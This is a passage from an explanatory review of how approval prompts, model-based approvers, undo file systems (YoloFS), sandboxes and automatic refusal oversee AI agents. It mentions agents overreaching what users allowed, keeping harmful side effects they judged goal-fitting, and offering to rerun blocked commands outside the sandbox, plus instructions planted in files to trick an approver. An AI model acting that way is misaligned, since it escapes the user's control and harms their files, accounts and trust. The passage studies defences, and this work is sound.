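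A separate model can consider more of the context. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a research system from Microsoft, includes the instructions for such a model. The model must answer yes or no to whether an action needs approval, based on whether the action is irreversible or potentially harmful, and must answer yes when unsure. For example, typing sensitive information into a website needs approval, but an ordinary search does not.

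The approver in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) is a model with better evidence. The system runs a command reversibly, records what the command did, and gives the model the record and the user's task. The model checks separately for access to passwords, changes to security settings and anything the command set up to happen later. Its developers tell it to treat everything in the record as evidence, never as instructions, so that nobody can get a command approved simply by putting an instruction in a file. If the model refuses, the system reverses the command and tells the agent why.

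A separate model can still be wrong, and Michael and Roesner found that the automatic reviewers in commercial agents gave users little insight or control. The safest arrangement is probably to combine a separate model with fixed rules. The rules would set a minimum colour for each kind of action, such as red for deleting data without a backup. The model could raise the colour if the context looked suspicious, but could not lower it. The agent would explain the reason for the action but would not influence the colour. This should make green requests for dangerous actions rarer, but it would also produce more false red ones, so the rules would have to reserve the red minimum for very few actions.

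### Undo, sandboxes and automatic refusal

Developers can lower the risk not only by improving the request but also by changing the action so that a mistake does less harm. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that makes most changes reversible. When an agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS keeps the original and stores the change separately, while the agent continues as if the change were real. At the end, the user sees a list of what the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed and decides whether to keep it, a decision the agent cannot make itself.

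YoloFS also saves the state of the files after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and undo it if something looks wrong. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the agent judged that the changes fit its goal, but they remained in storage for the user to reject. Agents succeeded on 99 per cent of 112 routine tasks, the same rate as before, and interrupted users less.

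YoloFS changes the hazard itself. Deleting a folder is a red action on an ordinary computer, but under YoloFS it could be green until the user accepts the changes. Marking it red before then would waste the user's attention.

Undo cannot make an agent unread a password or recall an e-mail or a payment, so YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent reads certain files. Suppose the agent builds a program that includes a malicious component, which tries to read the user's private login key. An ordinary approval request would show only a familiar build command. YoloFS lets the build run but blocks the attempt to read the key and prompts the user about that specific file, so the request is easy to answer and doesn't look routine.

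Letting people review a finished batch of changes has a similar advantage. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because related actions are easier to judge together, and they suggest that software first check anything that does not need human judgement. But people may skim a long list of changes, so the final review could use the same colours to give permanent deletions priority over renamed files.

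A sandbox also limits damage, by restricting which files a command can reach. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes were often too tight for legitimate work, such as running tests, yet still let agents harm the files inside them. Forty-one reports involved a poor fit of this kind. When a command fails inside the sandbox, many agents offer to run it again outside, which brings back the approval requests the sandbox was meant to avoid. Some users then turn the sandbox off.

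When the user has clearly forbidden an action, refusing it automatically makes more sense than asking for approval. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitoring software behind their requests without human participants, and it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When the software blocked whatever it judged forbidden or could not assess, the share of cases in which one agent caused a harmful effect fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, though the agent completed slightly fewer harmless tasks. The volunteers had approved 24.2 per cent of harmful requests even with the best version. The two tests used different measures, so the comparison only suggests that software stops recognisable violations more reliably than people do.

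Automatic refusal depends on good rules, and users may not write them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting e-mail and arranging a trip. Some approved each action, some relied on the assistant to ask when unsure, and some wrote standing rules first. Salerno and colleagues report that, among 113 participants, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and that people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. Developers should therefore supply sensible default refusals rather than rely on users to write them.

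Once undo, sandboxes and refusals handle most actions, the remaining requests should be few and hard to judge, such as a large payment or a message to every customer. A red mark on these could prompt people to slow down, and the request could include a one-sentence explanation of the consequence, as Hossain and colleagues' did. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking what assumption the person's approval depends on, which is harder to answer by reflex than a yes-or-no question.

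They also propose a way to check whether people are still paying attention. An organisation can plant a few requests that it knows to be bad, make sure that approving them has no effect, and count how many are approved. If staff start to miss them in the afternoon, the organisation can schedule breaks or send them fewer requests. The counts would also provide real data on reviewer fatigue, which Turan had to assume.
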